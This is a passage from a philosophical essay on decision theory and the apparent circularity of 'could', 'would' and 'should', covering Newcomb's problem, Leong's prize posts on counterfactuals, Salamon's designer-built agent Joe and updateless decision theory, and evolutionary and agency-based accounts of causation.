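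One reply is that adding a special kind of fact doesn't help. If a program picks the option with the highest U, adding "saving the miners is irreducibly right" to its database won't change its behavior unless its selection rule also refers to that entry. The same problem appeared with proof-based agents, which had to follow their rule for choosing rather than treat it as another premise. A person can likewise accept any fact and still ask why it matters to their choice.

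A non-naturalist will answer that this confuses reasons with motives. Someone who ignores a proof has still seen a proof, and a burglar who doesn't care about his victims still has a reason to leave them alone. This is a fair answer to the charge that such facts are useless because some agents ignore them, but it doesn't show that they exist. The main evidence for them is how different "she should jump" sounds from every description of her situation, and anyone persuaded by the temperature example will not give that difference much weight.

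### What a decision theory can leave open

A decision theory doesn't have to settle this dispute. Yudkowsky and Parfit could fill in the miners' table with the same numbers and agree that the rescuers should block neither shaft. They would still disagree about what makes a saved life valuable, but the calculation takes that value as an input.

The theory does have to specify which options go on the list, whose information determines the probabilities and which "would" supplies the outcomes. Otherwise, it doesn't settle what Professor Procrastinate, the rescuers or the agent in Newcomb's problem should do. Its rule for combining probabilities with utilities also needs a defense, since someone can ask why she should maximize an average. Part of the usual defense appeals only to the agent's own goals. Suppose she prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a cent each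 time to swap a drink for one she prefers. After three swaps she has the drink she started with and three cents less. If she cares about money at all, she has a reason to avoid such preferences, whatever the truth about morality.

Some moral standards don't fit the formula. A person may believe that she must never lie, however much good a lie would do. If a lie has a finite negative utility, a large enough benefit will outweigh it. If its utility is minus infinity, every option with even the slightest chance of leading her to lie also scores minus infinity, so the formula ranks all those options equally. Representing her standard would therefore require changing the formula as well as the utilities.

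## Whether the definitions presuppose the words they define

Moore explained what someone could do by what would happen if she chose to do it. Goodman could say what would have happened to a match only if he already knew what else would have been true. In Newcomb's problem, people defend their reading of "would" partly by pointing out how well agents would do with it. One can turn this pattern into an argument that nobody has reduced the words at all:

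1. What an agent could do depends on what would happen if she chose differently.
2. What would happen depends on which changes are possible. For example, could the prediction in Newcomb's problem have been different along with her choice?
3. Several exact rules answer such questions, and they disagree. To choose among them, we ask which one an agent should use.
4. An agent should use the rule that would work out best, of those she could use.
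5. So explaining any of the three words eventually requires the other two.

The first two premises don't hold for every definition. A program can list every command it hasn't ruled out without working out what any of them would lead to, and it can calculate a conditional probability without determining which changes are possible. The third and fourth premises are harder to avoid. Someone who defends the evidential formula by saying that its followers end up richer is comparing rules by their results, and so is someone who replies that those followers would have had another $1,000 if they had taken both boxes.

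### Circles that stop a program

Goodman's circle would keep a program from ever returning an answer. To determine whether the match would have lit, the program must first determine whether the match would still have been dry. That depends on whether the match would still have been unlit, which is the original question.

A definition can refer to itself without causing this problem. For example, the factorial of a positive whole number is that number times the factorial of the number below it, and the factorial of 0 is 1. A program that uses this definition to calculate the factorial of 3 calls itself three times, until it reaches 0, and then returns 6.

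Other circular definitions don't interfere with the calculation, but they leave us without an independent reason to trust it. If someone checks a 30-centimeter ruler against itself, it will pass even if it is a centimeter short, and she can still use it to get a definite length for anything she measures. Similarly, the program that hums on the doormat calculates without difficulty, and if we used its own numbers to decide which program to run, we would run that one.

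So the circularity raised by premises 1 and 2 could make a definition impossible to compute, and a programmer has to remove it before the program will work. The circularity raised by premises 3 and 4 could undermine only the definition's justification, which matters when two working programs give different advice.

### Unicorns and fountains of gold

In *The Nature of Counterfactuals*, Leong argues that we can justify counterfactuals only by reasoning that already uses them. He asks why people don't construct crazy ones, such as one where publishing his post makes the world explode. The obvious answer, that agents who reasoned this way would do badly, requires us to imagine those agents in various possible worlds and decide which worlds to include.

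Suppose an agent considers only two worlds, ours and one with unicorns and fountains of gold, and thinks they are equally likely. Quitting her job to look for a fountain is worth 1,000 in the second world and −10 in ours, while staying is worth 0 in both (these numbers are invented). She therefore values quitting at 495. If we tell her that people who reason like this do badly, she will disagree, because they do very well on average across the worlds she considers possible. In general, an agent who starts with a set of worlds W will judge that other agents also do best by using W, except where the choice of worlds makes no difference.

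Leong accepts the circularity, which he thinks may be better than reaching a point where no justification is available. He compares his view to Kant's theory that the mind imposes basic concepts, such as causation, on experience. Unlike Kant, he allows evidence to change the starting assumptions, as relativity changed what physicists believed about space and time. The circularity is therefore less worrying for the fountain hunter, who may eventually notice that she has found no gold. But evidence can't help to choose between two rules that give the same answer about everything that ever happens, such as the two ways of filling in the missing payoff in Newcomb's problem.

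### Replies to Leong

In January 2022, in *$1000 USD prize*, Leong offered $1000 for the best post about this circularity. Some readers replied that there was no circularity, because Judea Pearl's method already computes counterfactuals from simpler operations. One of them gave a program that models a lawn. It rains half the time, the sprinkler runs only when it isn't raining, and either one wets the grass. The program tests whether the grass would have been wet without the sprinkler by making two copies of the lawn with the same weather and switching the sprinkler off in the second. It runs many times and keeps only the runs in which the sprinkler in the first copy came on. It wasn't raining in any of those runs, so the second lawn is always dry.

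Leong objected that a method can leave the word out and still depend on it. Prediction, for instance, seems to involve imagining several outcomes. The programmer answered that "prediction" here just means calculating a conditional probability. Leong holds that a machine could manipulate the symbols without the concept, but that we would need the concept to understand what the machine was doing, since even an instruction like "if you receive this string, do that" contains an "if".

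Running the lawn program doesn't seem to require counterfactuals, because a machine can execute that "if" by checking which string it has received. But a better version of Leong's objection is that understanding the program may require them. A machine that prints "7,336" may be adding two numbers, or it may print "7,336" whatever anyone types. To say that it is adding, we have to say what it would have printed for other numbers.

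The same reader pointed out that mathematicians use definitions that are arguably circular but entirely sensible. An everyday example is "the tallest person in the room", which identifies someone by comparing her with a group that includes her. We can still find her by measuring everybody.

Another reply was that this circularity isn't specific to counterfactuals, because every belief faces what philosophers call the problem of the criterion. We need to know some truths to test which methods of reasoning are reliable, but we need a reliable method to know those truths. Leong agreed that all knowledge is circular in this way, but he thought counterfactuals were harder to do without than most concepts. People can reason about many things without mentioning chairs, for example, but about hardly anything without considering what would happen if something were different.

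A participant named tailcalled proposed a way to exclude crazy counterfactuals without asking which agents do best. Suppose a theory says that a ball falls wherever someone actually drops one, but would have flown upward anywhere else. No observation contradicts this theory, but it has to list every place where someone drops a ball. The ordinary law of gravity needs no list because it is the same everywhere. If we prefer theories that need less information, we should conclude that a ball would have fallen in those other places too. This is a good reason to reject exploding worlds and flying balls, but it gives little help with Newcomb's problem, where "the prediction would have matched her choice" and "the box would have held what it in fact holds" are both short.

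### Building Joe

Salamon approached the circularity by imagining a designer who has to build an agent called Joe to earn utility for her. The designer uses her own "could" to list the machines she might build and her own "would" to predict how each would do. Joe's "could" and "would" then come from hers.

Salamon's main assumption was that Joe affects the world only through his policy. A predictor may respond to what Joe would do in situations that never arise, but nothing may respond to how his wiring produces those actions. Let U(π) be the utility the designer expects if she builds a machine with policy π. Then:

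1. Every machine she could build has some policy. If π* is the policy with the highest U, no machine can score more than U(π*).
2. She can put her own method of calculating U inside Joe. When he observes *x*, he works out π* and takes the action that π* gives for *x*.
3. Joe's policy is then π*. By the assumption, the extra wiring makes no difference, so he scores U(π*).

Joe therefore does as well as any machine could by following the policy his designer would have chosen. This is updateless decision theory, because Joe evaluates policies using the probabilities his designer had before Joe observed anything.

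The counterfactual mugging problem illustrates the difference. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks Joe for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives him $10,000, but only if it predicts that he would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, and Joe knows it. An agent who uses that information sees only a loss of $100 and refuses. But before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing had an expected value of $0. Joe pays because his designer would have wanted him to.

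Salamon noticed that policies are hard to define when two agents can see each other's. Suppose Joe and another agent must each cooperate or defect after seeing the other's policy. If the other agent has 3 policies, each of Joe's policies must pick an action in response to each of them, so Joe has 2³ = 8 policies. By the same reasoning, the other agent then needs 2⁸ = 256 policies, and so on. Each agent must have more policies than the other, which is impossible. The derivation works only when the observations and actions come from fixed lists.

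### When the wiring matters

The assumption fails in Salamon's case of a machine whose heat matters as much as its actions. Suppose Joe looks after a freezer full of vaccines, with these invented values:

| Machine | Value of its policy | Damage from its heat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares its options before every action | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Looks up the same actions in a table | 10 | 0 | 10 |
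| Simple thermostat | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The top two machines have the same policy but different totals, so a machine's policy no longer determines how well it does. If the table is too big to store, the designer should build the thermostat, which doesn't compare anything. Salamon thought such cases might become common in a distant future where people packed matter with computers running close to the physical limits of efficiency.

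A commenter objected that the assumption is never quite true, because a machine has to finish computing in time to act. Salamon could include the timing in the policy, so that braking now and braking in ten seconds count as different actions. This accounts for the time a machine takes to compute, but not for the heat it gives off while computing.

### Is the regress harmless?

If Joe's "would" comes from his designer, the designer's own "would" has to come from somewhere too. Salamon called this regress "non-vicious". She thought we could learn something by making it explicit and asking which decision theories a designer with a given theory would build into her agents.

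She was right that the regress doesn't stop Joe from working. Joe contains a finished copy of his designer's method and can calculate without knowing where she got it. We can also answer some of Salamon's questions about designers. Suppose Joe is going to face Newcomb's problem:

| | The predictor examines Joe after she builds him | The predictor examined the designer before she built Joe |
|---|---|---|
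| She uses causal decision theory | Joe takes one box | Joe takes both boxes |
| She uses functional decision theory | Joe takes one box | Joe takes one box |

In the left column, building a one-boxer causes the predictor to put the million in the box, so both designers build a one-boxer. In the right column, the box is already full or empty when the designer starts work. A causal decision theorist concludes that nothing she builds can change what is in the box, and that a two-boxing Joe will get $1,000 more.

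The right column shows why the regress doesn't settle the dispute. Joe's advice depends on his designer's "would", and adding a designer for the designer raises the same question about the new designer. A designer who thought humming on a doormat was worth 40 would build a Joe who hums. So the regress doesn't interfere with computation, but it doesn't provide an independent justification either.

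*Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals*, a later post by Leong, discusses a similar argument from Stephen Casper. Casper imagines someone outside the universe who uses causal decision theory to choose the source code of an agent inside it, and argues that she should program the agent to use functional decision theory. Leong asks why anyone should trust this recommendation if causal decision theory is mistaken. He answers that we have to start reasoning from somewhere and can revise our starting point as we go, a process philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

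This seems a reasonable way to discover that a theory recommends its own replacement. However, Casper's argument also depends on whether the outsider's edit changes every copy of the agent or only one machine. Causal and functional decision theorists already disagree about this choice between a logical and a physical intervention.

### Starting from the agent

Another way out of the circle is to leave one of the words unexplained and use it to explain the others. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, suggested in 1929 that for someone deliberating, her own present action is the only thing that is ultimately open. Huw Price and Peter Menzies later developed this idea into a theory of causation. On their view, A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B.

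Suppose there is a storm on 20% of days, but on 90% of the days when a barometer's needle falls by itself. If someone who wants a storm pushes the needle down on many randomly chosen days, storms will follow about 20% of the time, the same as the overall rate. So pushing the needle is not a way to get a storm, and the needle's fall doesn't cause one. She can learn this from what happens when she acts, without a theory of possible worlds.

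In *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, Fernandes similarly separates the counterfactuals people use for control from those they use to reason about evidence. "If the needle had fallen, a storm would have been coming" makes sense as a remark about evidence, but it is useless as advice to someone who wants a storm. She argues that accounts like Lewis's have problems because they use a single relation for both purposes.

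The obvious objection is that "bringing about" just means "causing". Menzies and Price answered that people learn the phrase by doing things and seeing what follows, rather than from a definition, much as they learn "red" by seeing red things. Events that nobody can produce, such as earthquakes, raise a further difficulty. Menzies and Price replied that such events resemble others that people can produce, so we can extend the idea to them.

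Ismael points out that people can't be wrong about what they will decide when they answer the question by deciding. This helps explain why an agent can treat her own choice as a starting point, but it also makes Newcomb's problem difficult again. An agent who treats her choice as though it had no history can't infer anything from it about the closed box, so she takes both boxes, whereas one who considers what happened to everyone who chose before her takes only the closed box.

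Participants in the discussion under *$1000 USD prize* disagreed about which word should come first. One had argued in an earlier essay that agency is more basic than physics, because a scientific theory has to be one that somebody is *able* to refute, and "able" implies freedom. Leong replied that science needs only "if I ran this experiment and got this result, the theory would be false", and not also "I could have run it", so he preferred to start from counterfactuals. The participant considered the two statements pretty much equivalent, and added that two theories don't really conflict unless they differ about some possible situation. For example, the theory that all swans are white and the theory that a certain lake has black ones differ about what someone would see at the lake.

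Whichever word the definitions start from remains unreduced, as "point" does in geometry. This may not matter much for a robot, because its engineers can list its commands and it can record what follows each one. For people, Price's theory might reduce "cause", and perhaps "would", but it doesn't let us derive that the walker could take her umbrella from a description of her body.

### Procedures that survived

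*Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”*, the post by tailcalled that won Leong's prize, explains the words by their history. Evolution produced many organisms with slightly different genes, and some left more descendants than others. Creatures that expected the world to explode whenever they moved presumably left few. On this account, people reason about causes because their ancestors did and reproduced, a process that didn't require anyone to compare possible worlds.

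The explanation builds on an argument about designers. It compares two programs that behave identically, except that one follows causal decision theory in more situations. tailcalled argues that if a program affects the world only through its outputs, that program will do better on average, because in each of the additional situations it picks the output with the best expected effects. The argument also assumes unlimited computation and a designer who cares only about consequences, and tailcalled admits that none of these assumptions is realistic. The assumption about outputs is stricter than Salamon's because it excludes predictors who respond to what an agent would have done. That is why tailcalled arrives at causal decision theory and Salamon at an updateless one.

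We can describe what "evolution kept the procedures that worked" means without using a "would". Suppose 50 foragers use procedure A and 50 use procedure B. The A group has 120 offspring, who inherit A, and the B group has 60, who inherit B. A's share has risen from a half to two thirds. This compares two groups that both existed, so the description needs no counterfactuals.

But the A group may have lived in a valley with more food. To say that A *worked*, we have to say that its users would have had fewer offspring with B. The count alone explains which procedure became common, but we need the counterfactual to explain why. tailcalled notes that the explanation by count holds even if the extra offspring were a side effect, but finds the causal explanation more enlightening. tailcalled also concedes that Leong's circle may return here.

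History also can't settle cases that our ancestors never faced. They never faced Newcomb's problem, where the boxes are filled according to a scan of the chooser's brain, so creatures that would take one box could have done as well as creatures that would take both.

We could instead let programs face Newcomb's problem now and keep the successful ones. Suppose the predictor examines each program, and we copy the programs in proportion to their winnings. One-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000, so each one-boxer leaves 90 times as many copies. But suppose we fill closed boxes in identical pairs, make one copy of a program take only its closed box and another copy take both of its boxes, and keep whichever action earned more. Taking both boxes then always earns $1,000 more. Both methods use only actual winnings, but they measure success differently. A commenter on tailcalled's post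 argued more generally that judging whether one decision theory outperforms another already requires a decision theory.
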